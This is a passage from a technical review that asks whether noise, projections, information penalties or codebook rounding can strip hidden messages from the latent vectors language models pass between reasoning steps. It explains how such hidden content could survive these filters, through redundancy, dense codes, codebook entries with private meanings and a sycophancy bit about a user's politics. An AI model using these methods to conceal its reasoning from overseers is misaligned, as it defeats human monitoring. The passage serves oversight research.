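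The theorem is true almost by definition, since it excludes any noise strong enough to change a token. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so some draws will be that strong. The theorem also assumes that the model always picks the most likely token instead of sampling.

Latent reasoning chooses no token between steps, so errors carry over. The second theorem treats each latent vector as a function *f* of the previous one, plus fresh noise. Let *L* be the largest factor by which *f* can stretch the distance between two vectors. After *M* steps, the average squared error is at most

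*dσ*² × (1 − *L*²ᴹ)/(1 − *L*²),

where *dσ*² is the average squared length of the noise added at one step. When *L* is exactly 1, the limit is *M* × *dσ*². Zou and colleagues state the result as an equation, but their proof only establishes an upper limit.

The limit depends heavily on *L*. With Coconut's six steps, it is 1.3 times the squared noise of a single step if *L* is 0.5, 6 times if *L* is 1, and 103 times if *L* is 1.5. A model that shrinks differences between vectors can tolerate noise over any number of steps, but noise may soon overwhelm a model that stretches them.

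CODI may be closer to the first kind and Coconut to the second. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, measured the distance between successive latent vectors in GPT-2 versions of both models. The distances shrank in CODI but grew sharply midway through in Coconut. This is only indirect evidence, because the distances along one path can shrink without nearby paths converging on it. The researchers also added noise to the embeddings of the question. In versions of the models with extra training on each latent step, this shifted Coconut's vectors by a larger proportion of their length than CODI's, partly because Coconut's vectors were already shorter. The researchers did not report how accuracy changed.

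The second theorem also leaves out attention. Later steps can read every earlier latent vector directly, so a number stored in the first vector can reach the answer without passing through the other five, and noise in those five need not damage it. A hidden message can bypass noise in later vectors in the same way.

To test their account, Zou and colleagues added noise to two GPT-2 models, one that reasons in writing and a Coconut model with six latent steps. They tested the models on 330 GSM8K problems and 300 ProsQA puzzles, using a single random seed for every experiment. In the model that reasons in writing, they added the noise to the final hidden state, just before the model chose a token. Its accuracy stayed level under weak noise, then dropped sharply as the noise grew stronger. Coconut's accuracy began to decline at the lowest noise levels and kept falling.

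That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that Coconut is barely affected at a ratio of 0.2, but the two curves lack a common scale and may be compatible. The shape of Zou and colleagues' curves is also less informative than they suggest. They predict that the share of accuracy a model keeps is Φ(Δ/(√*C* *σ*)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, Δ is the gap between the two highest token scores, and *C* reflects how much the noise grows on its way to the output. This formula gives a level stretch followed by a decline for any fixed gap above zero.

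They argue that Coconut's gap is close to zero because its vocabulary readouts don't strongly favor any one token. If the top token has probability *p*, the gap is at least ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 4.6 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.4 when *p* is 0.6. In their GSM8K example, *p* was between 0.2 and 0.5, which is too low for the formula to guarantee a gap but doesn't show that the gap was small. Coconut also doesn't choose a token at a latent step, so the gap matters directly only when it writes the answer.

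Adding noise hurt Coconut's performance much less on ProsQA than on GSM8K. Zou and colleagues take this to mean that imprecision is acceptable when exploring a puzzle but not when doing arithmetic. However, removing the vectors altogether hardly affects ProsQA scores, so the result may only confirm that the model does not use them on that task.

### Training with noise

Most of these losses came from adding noise to models after training, when they had no chance to adapt. Training with the noise should reduce them, because the model would learn to store useful content in strong, well-separated vectors and to ignore small differences when reading them.

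There are hints that this works. Training CycleGAN's networks with noise improved their translations. Wang and colleagues' Coconut model, which had trained with dropout, lost only a little accuracy when they left the same amount on after training. Tu and colleagues found that adding a little noise to their target vectors during training made the model more robust, which may partly explain how well it withstood noise later. But none of these studies compared two latent reasoning models that differed only in whether noise disturbed their vectors during training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

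Unfortunately, the same training would teach a model to protect hidden content. The standard way to send a message through noise is redundancy, or storing the same information more than once. Suppose a decoder reading one hidden bit from a single noisy vector is wrong 16% of the time. If the model writes the bit into all six of its vectors and the decoder combines them, the error rate falls to 0.7%.

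In the grass-cutting problem, the model could protect "2 inches" in the same way. Training rewards redundancy only for content that improves the answer, whether or not a person could read it. If the hidden election year in Roger and Greenblatt's sycophancy experiment were stored in a vector, training with noise would strengthen it too, because it raised the score.

Developers could avoid this by adding noise only after training, just as Roger and Greenblatt would train their paraphraser last. A code that developed without noise might then be as fragile as CycleGAN's. But the useful reasoning wouldn't have been trained to withstand noise either, so the loss of capability would be closer to what Wang and colleagues measured.

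### Exact and approximate content

Noise can obscure some kinds of content in a text embedding while leaving others usable. Search engines use these vectors to find passages with similar meanings, but an attacker who obtains a vector can often reconstruct the original text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) tested noise as a defence. A small amount made the text much harder to reconstruct while search remained almost as good, but larger amounts ruined both search and reconstruction.

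The defence works because search needs less precision than reconstruction. For search, a vector only has to stay closer to relevant passages than to irrelevant ones, whereas reconstruction has to recover the exact words. A noise filter would have the same advantage if the useful reasoning were approximate and the hidden content exact. In arithmetic, however, the reasoning may well need more precision than the hidden content. The answer depends on whether the grass grows 2 inches or 3, while a hidden message might be a single yes or no.

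### How far noise resembles paraphrasing

Noise, like the changes a good paraphraser makes, is random and does not depend on the hidden message. Because it comes from a random number generator, it also avoids the risk that a paraphraser related to the model will share the model's tendencies.

Unlike paraphrasing, adding noise can change what a vector stands for, because noise moves the vector in every direction. It is like adding random typing errors to a text. The errors would garble a message hidden in punctuation or spacing, but they would also corrupt the numbers in a calculation, long before they made Roger and Greenblatt's 18 stock sentences hard to tell apart.

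Whether information survives noise therefore depends on how strongly the model encodes it, not on whether it is hidden. To imitate paraphrasing, developers would have to limit the noise to changes that preserve the meaning. In Tu and colleagues' work, the text of programs changed but their function stayed the same, which suggests that many such changes may be possible in some models.

Noise alone works best for removing faint signals. Against a strong code, it would probably destroy the reasoning before it removed the code. If Wang and colleagues' noise had the same magnitude as the vectors it replaced, each vector could still carry up to 200 bits at a ratio of 0.6, or about 13 freely chosen tokens. At that ratio, Coconut had already lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy.

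## Narrowing the channel between steps

Noise added after training damages useful reasoning because the model never learned to protect it. Developers could instead limit how much information passes between steps from the start of training. They could give each vector fewer dimensions, penalize the model during training for the information it passes on, or allow it fewer vectors. The hope is that a model with limited capacity will use it for reasoning and leave out hidden messages.

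### Fewer dimensions

A low-rank projection keeps only some of the directions in which a vector can vary. To build one, developers would collect many latent vectors and subtract their average, *m*. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the direction in which the remainders vary most, the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the columns of a matrix *U* are the first *k* directions, the filter replaces each vector *v* with

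*m* + *UU*ᵀ(*v* − *m*).

In GPT-2, the filtered vector still has 768 numbers, but *k* numbers are enough to specify it. Vectors that differ only in the dropped directions become identical, so the filter puts vectors into a standard form.

The filter erases a hidden signal only if the signal lies in a direction the filter drops. A filter that keeps the first 100 directions removes a bit hidden in the 500th, but it lets through the same bit written as a tiny shift along the first, which weak noise might have erased. A simple signal may also need little space. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), a small network trained to detect from a model's hidden state when to stop thinking needed only 107 of the state's 5,376 numbers.

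The method assumes that directions in which the vectors vary little have little effect on the model. Measurements by Aswal and colleagues cast doubt on this. At each latent step, they took the directions that most affect the prediction error, enough to cover 95% of the total sensitivity, and measured how much of the vector's length lay in them. The last column below gives the share that the same number of random directions would typically hold.

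| Model and task | Numbers per vector | Sensitive directions | Share of length | Share in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2, GSM8K | 768 | 127 | 37% | 41% |
| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | 768 | 36 | 31% | 22% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 2,048 | 303 | 57% | 38% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 2,048 | 168 | 55% | 29% |
| Coconut, GPT-2, ProsQA | 768 | 12 | 3% | 12% |

In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the directions that matter for arithmetic account for no more of the vectors' length than random directions do, so a projection could easily drop some of them. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the vectors' length, not how much they vary. The directions that matter also change from step to step, especially in CODI, so each step might need its own projection.

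*LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers found that a model's hidden states during written reasoning lie close to a low-dimensional space, and trained a latent reasoning model to match them only within that space. With Llama-3.1-8B, the latent model solved 79.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.6% for written reasoning and 61.1% for CODI. On a version with larger, less common numbers, it solved 26.1%, compared with 34.3% for written reasoning. But the projection is used only in the training objective. The finished model's vectors keep all their dimensions, and the matching objective doesn't constrain what the model does with those outside that space.

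Even a real projection would not guarantee a low limit on how many bits get through. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compress four tokens into one vector and recover them. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover over 99.9% of the tokens. Four tokens from their vocabulary can carry up to 68 bits. At 16 bits each, ten numbers can nominally hold 160 bits, so a filter would also need noise or rounding to set a tighter limit.

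### A price on information

The variational information bottleneck adds the noise during training and penalizes the model for overcoming it. It changes a latent step in three ways.

1. For each number in the vector, the model outputs a mean, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*.
2. The software draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The next step receives only the draw.
3. Training minimises the usual task loss plus *β* × *D*. Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's bell curve is from a fixed reference curve with mean 0 and spread 1, called the prior. Developers choose *β*, the price.

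For a single number,

*D* = ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²).

*D* is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the total for a vector is the sum over its numbers. If the model always outputs a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, *D* is zero and the vector is pure noise. To send any information, the model has to move the mean or change the spread, and either change raises *D* above zero.

The average of *D* also limits how much information gets through. Let *X* be everything the model has to work with before the step, and *Z* the vector it sends. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the average divergence between the distribution of *Z* for one particular input and its distribution over all inputs, *p*(*z*). Since *p*(*z*) is hard to calculate, the method uses the prior, *r*(*z*), in its place. The derivation in *CyIN* (2026), a paper on learning from incomplete multimedia data, relies on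 the fact that this substitution can only raise the figure:

average *D* = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + KL(*p*(*z*) ‖ *r*(*z*)) ≥ *I*(*X*; *Z*).

The last inequality holds because a divergence is never negative. A hidden message can reach *Z* only through *X*, so the same limit applies to it.

Suppose a model uses one number to record whether the grass in the earlier problem grows 2 inches or 3 between cuts. It sets the mean to −1 for 2 inches and +1 for 3, with a spread of 0.5. Then *D* is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The message contains only one bit, which is slightly below this limit. The next step can read the sign of the number and will be wrong about 2% of the time. With a spread of 1, *D* falls to 0.5 nats, but the error rate rises to 16%. The value of *β* determines how training balances a lower *D* against more errors.

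Like Roger and Greenblatt's capacity figures, this limit is an average, so a 30-bit message sent on one question in a thousand adds only about 0.03 bits to it. The model also sets its own means and spreads, and no penalty applies after training, so it might send much more on an unfamiliar question. To limit the information in every vector, developers would have to cap the means and set a minimum spread. This amounts to applying Shannon's limit for noise to a model that has trained with that noise.

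Coconut's objective includes no such penalty. Zou and colleagues still model its training as an information bottleneck with some finite *β*. This may usefully describe what training tends to do, but it doesn't limit what a Coconut vector can carry.

### Four tokens in one vector

Shao and colleagues used this kind of penalty, though their goal was a more efficient language model rather than a filter. Their ten-number vectors were too brittle to use, because a slight error in one could make it decode into completely unrelated text. So they expanded the vector to 128 numbers, added the penalty with *β* at 0.001, and randomly deleted some tokens and vector entries during training. The spreads settled at about 0.3, and the network still recovered over 99.9% of the tokens.

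A spread of 0.3 allows up to 222 bits per vector if the average square of each mean is 0.91, which makes each number's total variance match the prior's. That is more than three times what four tokens can carry, and the network uses the extra capacity for redundancy, so a channel that tolerates noise this well is not especially narrow.

At first, the penalty also turned 71 of the 128 numbers into pure noise and lowered the language model's score from 3.99 to 3.48 on BrierLM, a measure of text prediction that runs from 0 to 100. Shao and colleagues solved this by removing any incentive to push a number's divergence below 0.5 nats, which raised the score to 4.13. That change would make a filter much less useful, because 0.5 nats for each of the 128 numbers adds up to 92 bits per vector. Raising *β* to 0.1 lowered token recovery to about 99% and sharply reduced the score.

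In the main comparison, a 371-million-parameter model that predicts one such vector at a time scored 5.72, against 6.05 for an ordinary model with 281 million parameters. The vector model needed 44% less computation to train and 34% less to run, because it produces four tokens per step. With one token per vector, the method needed more computation than an ordinary model and performed worse.

However, this model decodes each vector into four tokens and takes those tokens as its next input, because performance dropped noticeably when the researchers fed the vectors back directly. An overseer could therefore read or paraphrase everything that passes between its steps. Large Concept Models, a 2024 design from Meta, predicted a vector for a whole sentence at a time. Shao and colleagues criticise this design's network for turning sentences into vectors as computationally heavy and fragile.

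### Fewer vectors

Each latent vector that a model feeds back gives it more room for information and another pass through its layers. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of vectors in a model based on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that answers questions about images. In training, they divided each written solution into as many parts as there were vectors, and a small second model had to predict the next part from each vector.

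| Latent vectors | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 3 | 74.8% |
| 4 | 74.4% |
| 6 | 73.9% |
| 8 | 73.4% |

On the same benchmarks, the original Qwen3-VL averaged 63.9% when it answered directly and 72.6% when it reasoned in writing. Two vectors therefore did about as well as written reasoning, though CoLT's additional training may explain part of that. On SeedBench, one of the four benchmarks, cutting the chain from three vectors to one after training lowered the score from 77.5% to 72.3%. Training with one vector from the start did no better, at 71.8%.

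Other models also do worse with too many vectors. In *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut's accuracy generally rose as the number of vectors increased from one to four, then dropped sharply at five. *ImgCoT* (2026) found a similar rise and fall with a small Qwen model, and suggests that a fixed amount of training data cannot teach a model to use so many possible combinations of vectors. Harder problems seem to need more vectors. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) judged four too few and chose 16.

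Some of the vectors may contribute nothing. In a Coconut model based on Llama-3.1-8B, *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that the vectors for different questions became nearly identical after two steps. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) attributed most of the effect of latent reasoning in another model to the moment it enters latent mode. On problems that this model had solved with latent reasoning, setting the vectors to zero lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, but replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 21 problems, so the exact sizes of the drops are unreliable.

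Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuLaR*, trained models to compress a whole written solution into a single vector. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 38.6% of grade-school problems, about half the rate that Solgi and colleagues' version achieved with written reasoning, though the training methods differed. On MATH, four models with one to eight billion parameters averaged 11.9% with one vector, compared with 7.8% for an earlier method, CoLaR, which used about 62 vectors.

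Reducing eight vectors to one would be a weak filter, because a single vector still has plenty of room for a message. Kuratov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could read nearly 5,000 bits from one. A stronger reason to use fewer vectors is to shorten any hidden reasoning. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six vectors allow about 72 consecutive layers of unwritten computation and three allow about 36. Some hidden plans may need more steps than that, but a stored answer or a yes-or-no signal needs hardly any.

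### What a tight channel squeezes out

Penalizing the information passed between steps removes messages that do nothing for the task, because they add to the penalty without improving the answer. When content does improve the answer, whether training keeps it depends only on whether the benefit outweighs the penalty.

Suppose *β* is 0.1, so that sending one bit as in the grass example incurs a penalty of 0.082 nats. In Roger and Greenblatt's sycophancy experiment, a single bit could record whether the user is conservative. If that bit raised the probability of the answer that training rewards from 54% to 80%, it would reduce the loss by ln(0.80/0.54) = 0.39 nats, nearly five times the penalty. A bit that records the result of double-checking a sum, and raises the probability of the right answer from 90% to 95%, would reduce the loss by only 0.054 nats, which is less than the penalty. Training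 would therefore keep the bit about the user's politics and drop the one about the sum, regardless of which a person could read.

Penalizing information more heavily could make things worse, because hidden content often takes fewer bits than the reasoning around it. The election year took 4.2 bits, while a written GSM8K solution can contain up to 390. Some tasks also need very little information. In *Latent Memory Palace* (2026), a robot's performance at stacking blocks stopped improving once its latent reasoning had four symbols with four possible values each. That amounts to 8 bits, which is still enough to hold the election year.

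Limited capacity also encourages dense codes. Ordinary language is redundant, which helps people follow it and notice mistakes, but a penalty on every bit pushes a model to remove that redundancy. Shao and colleagues saw something like this when they trained their compressor only to recover the tokens. It packed them so efficiently that neighbouring vectors could represent unrelated text. CycleGAN's hidden patterns arose from a similar lack of capacity.

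Written reasoning is also a narrow channel, and *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as lossy compression of the underlying thought. People can read it because models learned the language from them. Evidence from latent models likewise suggests that supervision matters more than the channel's width. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found that without the part of CODI's training that teaches written reasoning, the last vectors no longer reliably contained the intermediate results, although the channel was just as wide. Hu and colleagues' three vectors did no better than direct answering when the model was trained on answers alone.

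A more useful penalty would apply only to content that is missing from the written reasoning. *ReGuLaR* comes close to this, although its purpose was to improve accuracy. Its vectors have means and spreads, but the prior changes with each step. Wang, Liu and colleagues turn the matching part of the written solution into an image, and a vision network converts the image into the prior's mean. A vector that follows this prior incurs no penalty, however much it reveals about the written step. If *R* is the written step, the average divergence limits *I*(*X*; *Z* | *R*), the information that the vector carries beyond what the step already contains.

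The choice of prior affects what the penalty limits. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) uses a prior that depends on the question, so its penalty does not limit the information about the question that the vectors can carry.

Without the penalty, *ReGuLaR*'s average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems fell from 45.6% to 13.1%. The penalty is also the main way the written solutions guide the vectors, so this drop does not show that limiting information helps. A version without the random draws averaged 44.2%, so the draws did not reduce accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not test whether the penalty removes hidden content. Training could still favor a hidden code if it improved the answers enough to outweigh the penalty, and once training ends there is no written solution to compare the vectors with.

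## Rounding vectors to a codebook

Rounding limits the information in every vector, because a rounded vector can take only a finite number of values, whereas a penalty on information limits only the average number of bits per vector. Developers can round each number in the vector separately or replace the whole vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Using a codebook lets through far less information.

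### Rounding each number

Rounded to 4 bits per number, a 768-number GPT-2 vector can still carry 3,072 bits. Keeping only the sign of each number leaves 768 bits, about as much as 49 freely chosen GPT-2 tokens can carry. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-160M could read only about 400 to 500 bits from a vector of this size, so even a 768-bit limit may not constrain a real model.

Rounding each number, like adding weak noise, erases faint signals but not strong ones, and a model that trains with rounding can learn to send strong ones. (JPEG compression, which destroyed the hidden patterns in CycleGAN's maps, discards detail mainly by rounding.) Rounding also doesn't depend on meaning, so two vectors that stand for the same thing stay different if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

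### How a codebook works

Rounding whole vectors is called vector quantization. The filter measures the distance from a vector *v* to each of the *K* entries in the codebook and passes on the nearest entry in place of *v*. Suppose the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the vector is (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the next step receives (1, 0). The vector (0.8, −0.1) is also rounded to (1, 0), so a message encoded in the difference between those two vectors is lost.

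A codebook with 512 entries limits each step to log₂ 512 = 9 bits, or 54 bits over six steps. Coconut's six unrounded vectors nominally hold 73,728 bits. But 54 bits is still enough to encode the election year from Roger and Greenblatt's sycophancy experiment 12 times.

The limit applies to what passes from the end of one step to the start of the next. Within a step, the model computes with unrounded hidden states, and later positions can read them through attention. A hidden calculation therefore has to go through the codebook only if it needs more consecutive operations than the model has layers.

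Rounding causes a problem in training. A tiny change to *v* usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so training gets no signal about how to improve *v*. The standard solution is to copy the gradient, the signal that tells training which way to adjust each number, from the chosen entry straight to *v*, as if no rounding had happened. Training also adds two terms to the objective:

‖sg[*v*] − *e*‖² + *β*‖*v* − sg[*e*]‖².

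Here *e* is the chosen entry, and sg, short for "stop-gradient", means that training treats whatever is in the brackets as fixed. The first term, the codebook loss, moves the entry towards the vectors that round to it. The second term, weighted by *β*, keeps the vectors close to their entries.

An entry that is never the nearest one never moves, so it may stay unused forever. If a model uses only 20 of its 512 entries, each step can carry at most 4.3 bits. This problem, known as codebook collapse, makes the filter stricter than its designers intended and probably removes some useful reasoning.

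A codebook can learn a hidden code because its entries move towards the vectors that the model produces. In the grass-cutting example, 16 vectors all meant "2 inches". If they are close together, a single entry may cover them all, and rounding then removes all 4 hidden bits. If they are far apart and the codebook has enough entries, each may get its own, and rounding then removes nothing. Training also favours separate entries for vectors that lead to different answers, so it tends to preserve a code that improves the model's score.

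### Rounding hidden states inside a model

Interpretability research offers early evidence of what is lost in such rounding. To make a network's internal states easier to understand, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put a codebook after each attention head, each feedforward block (the other main component of a layer), or both. Each codebook replaced its input with the sum of the *k* entries closest to it in direction.

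One of their tests used an artificial language with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, where each state can lead to ten others. A small four-layer model had to continue sequences of states, written as digits. The table shows results with codebooks placed after both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks. The bit counts are calculated from the number of ways to choose *k* entries.

| Entries chosen (*k*) | Codebook size | Most bits per codebook | Next-token accuracy | Valid moves between states |
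|---|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | – | – | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 39 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 184 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 1,112 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

With one entry per codebook, next-token accuracy hardly changed, but a third of the model's moves became invalid. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of this damage because the next state is random, so even a perfect model often guesses the next digit wrong. A filter tested only on next-token prediction could therefore look much less harmful than it is. To regain nearly full performance, the model needed about 1,100 bits per codebook, although each hidden state had only 128 numbers.

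On Wikipedia text, codebooks placed after the attention heads lowered a 410-million-parameter model's next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, with eight entries selected from each codebook. A 160-million-parameter model without codebooks scored 46.8%, so rounding reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model to less than half its size. This model was trained together with its codebooks. When Tamkin and colleagues froze a model's weights and trained only the codebooks, performance was significantly worse, which suggests that adding codebooks to a finished model may work poorly.

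The codebooks rounded what each head or block added to the hidden state but left the running total unrounded, so information could bypass them. The experiment did not test a filter between reasoning steps, and the researchers did not look for hidden messages. They did mention a related worry that weakly active neurons might "smuggle" information between layers. A codebook entry is either on or off, so information can't be hidden in weak activity there.

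### Codes made from written reasoning

Most later work on codebooks for reasoning turns written solutions into short strings of codes rather than rounding a model's hidden states. Researchers add these codes to the model's vocabulary, and the model learns to write them like any other token. It has no latent vector to round when it reasons, so the results show how well a model can reason through a small set of symbols, not how a filter would affect a model like Coconut. All four systems below aim for shorter reasoning, and none was tested for hidden content.

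Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, trained an encoder to compress each chunk of 16 text tokens into one code. They used 1,024 codes for mathematics, 512 for mazes and 64 for logic puzzles. They then trained the language model on solutions in which codes replaced a random amount of text at the beginning.

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which gives a model 64 new tokens with random embeddings instead of compressing text. The model can generate a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before it answers. In the first stage of training, the model is given a written solution and generates the tokens from it, then produces the answer with access to the tokens but not the solution. Next, it learns to generate the tokens from the question alone. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers.

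*CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each step of a written solution one code from a codebook of 32 to 256. The code represents the kind of operation the step performs, such as addition. After a code, the model can write a short result in ordinary text.

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew written solutions as images, compressed the images with a network designed to read text from pictures, and rounded the resulting vectors to a codebook of 10,000 codes. They describe their system, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), as converting continuous latent states into discrete tokens, but those states come from the images of written solutions, not from the language model's own reasoning.

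| System | Codes | Model and task | Accuracy with codes | Written reasoning | No separate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Assorted, codes and text | 1,024 | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 84.1% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| Token Assorted, codes only | 1,024 | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 19.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 64 | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 90.8% | 92.6% | 85.8% |
| CIRF, with text results | 32–256 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 71.2% | 90.7% | 17.7% |
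| DLR | 10,000 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 62.2% | 83.1% | 27.4% |

*Token Assorted* has the best result relative to written reasoning, but that result seems to depend mostly on the text the model still writes. When codes replaced all the written reasoning, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 19.9%. The successful version still wrote an average of 194 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 210 for written reasoning, which is about the saving from replacing one 16-token chunk with a code. On ProsQA, GPT-2 scored 96.2% with 64 codes and 77.5% with written reasoning, but Hao and colleagues' model had already scored 95.5% after Coconut's curriculum with no vectors.

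CIRF also depends on text. A code can mark the next step as a multiplication, but the product is written in words or digits. Removing the less useful results lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.2% to 64.7%, and removing more lowered it to 54.7%. The model uses about four codes per problem, so together they can carry at most about 32 bits.

DLR is a cleaner test because it produces only codes before the answer. On GSM8K, it averaged 6.5 codes per problem, or about 86 bits, and scored 35 points higher than the same model trained to answer directly, but 21 points lower than written reasoning, which averaged 120 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, an eight-billion-parameter version scored 54.0% with about 30 codes, compared with 69.4% for written reasoning and 33.5% for direct answers. Accuracy rose as the codebook grew from 2,500 to 10,000 entries, then levelled off without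 closing the gap with written reasoning.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought appears to come closest to matching the accuracy of written reasoning without using it. The abstract tokens do seem to matter, since shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.8 points. But the model can also reason in its answer, which is not limited to abstract tokens. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it wrote an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, at most 128 of them abstract, and scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning. The 85.8% in the table also comes from a model that could explain its answers, so the abstract tokens may have contributed only about 5 points on MATH-500, and some of that may be due to reinforcement learning.

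Even with a small codebook, a long sequence of tokens can carry a lot of information. A token from a codebook of 64 carries at most 6 bits, but a sequence of 128 tokens carries up to 768 bits, as many as the signs of all the numbers in a GPT-2 vector. To limit hidden content, developers have to restrict both the size of the codebook and the number of steps.

### Whether rounding clears errors

Despite the drawbacks above, rounding should arguably make latent reasoning more accurate, because it stops the buildup of errors that Zou and colleagues' theorems describe. A later step cannot separate the error from the rest of the vector. Rounding removes a small error completely, since the slightly wrong vector and the right one have the same nearest codebook entry. In digital telephone networks, each relay likewise identifies the symbol it received and sends on a clean copy.

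A large error can still cause a vector to be rounded to the wrong entry. But the mistake then occurs at a specific step, and a model may be able to detect it, go back and try another option. With unrounded vectors, the reasoning goes wrong gradually, and there may be no single step to correct.

Rounding would help most when errors build up over many steps. Suppose a model stores a yes or no as +1 or −1, and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps without rounding, the combined error has a standard deviation of 1, and the sign is wrong 16% of the time. If the model rounds to the nearer of +1 and −1 at every step, the error in a single step has to reach ten standard deviations to flip the sign, which practically never happens. After only six steps, though, the unrounded value has the wrong sign about once in 45,000 attempts, so rounding would make little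 difference.

The main objection is that rounding discards a lot of useful information. Nobody would design an ordinary network that compressed its hidden states to about 16 bits every few layers, and Tamkin and colleagues found that rounding inside a model made it worse. One reply is that errors grow little within one pass through the layers, but over hundreds or thousands of passes they would do more damage than the lost detail. On this view, a short chain should keep its vectors continuous and a long one should round them from time to time. Ordinary models compressed to fewer bits after training don't settle this, because they weren't trained to make use of the rounding.

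The most direct test is in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where the model rounds its own states as it reasons. Its task is to find the value of every variable in a network, where some values are given and the rest are calculated from other variables by addition, subtraction or multiplication. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so a result of 23 or more wraps around, as hours do on a clock. The model runs its layers repeatedly over the whole problem, with more passes for larger problems. It was trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

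Without rounding, the model's states slowly degraded on larger problems. Rounding let it run for many more rounds without accumulating noise. The full system, which also had an error-correction mechanism, perfectly solved problems several times larger than those in its training. This is what we would expect from the argument, but the task suits rounding unusually well because every intermediate result is one of 23 exact values and training taught the model what its intermediate states should represent. Reasoning in ordinary language has no such list of correct states.

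The rounding in this experiment also limits the model less than it seems to, because the model keeps a separate state for each position in the problem. Even if each variable's state held only its value, about 4.5 bits, 128 variables could together carry 579 bits per round.

The systems based on written reasoning add little to the case for rounding. Chang, Liu and colleagues argue that DLR does better than models with continuous vectors because discrete codes prevent drift, but the continuous models in their comparison were very weak. They report that CODI solves 13.3% of GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B, while CODI's own paper reported 55.6% with the same base model. Lee and colleagues report 8.5% for CODI with Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Solgi and colleagues reported 61.1%. The training setups differed, so these comparisons can't show what rounding contributes. The chains are also only four to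 seven codes long on GSM8K, which is probably too short for much error to build up.

No study has yet compared two versions of a latent reasoning language model that differ only in whether they round their vectors. The argument that rounding clears errors looks right for long chains of exact operations, but the evidence suggests that rounding would lower accuracy on everything else.

If rounding does clear errors, it also makes hidden content harder to remove, because it protects a hidden message just as well as useful reasoning. Noise weakens a hidden bit at every step if the model only passes it along, but rounding restores a message to full strength each time if the message has its own entry in the codebook.

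### Codes with private meanings

Rounding gives vectors a standard form, but it doesn't make them readable. Training gives each codebook entry whatever meaning is useful, and an overseer can't infer that meaning from the entry's number. An entry may mean "multiply the last two numbers", "the user is conservative", or either one depending on which entry it follows.

The 18 stock sentences in Roger and Greenblatt's experiment were in effect a codebook. A filter that rounded every opening to the nearest of these sentences would have left the model's answers unchanged, because the model never used any other opening. Unlike paraphrasing, which treats the 18 sentences as equivalent, rounding preserves the differences between them.

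A codebook may not provide a true standard form, because if two entries have the same meaning, the choice between them can carry a hidden bit. Larger codebooks seem more likely to contain such duplicates. In CIRF, the highest cosine similarity between any two codes rose from 0.76 with 32 codes to 0.94 with 2,048.

Even so, a finite list is much easier to study than a continuous space. An overseer can collect every case where a model used a given code and look for what those cases have in common, or swap one code for another and see what changes. Researchers have checked the meanings of codes in several ways, some much more informative than others.

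In a model trained on an artificial language, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that became active for one particular state, with an average precision of 97.1%. When they replaced the codes for one state with those for another in the feedforward blocks, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. In language models, activating the codes for a topic such as dragons made the model write about it. These results show that a code has the effect its label suggests, but they don't rule out other effects.

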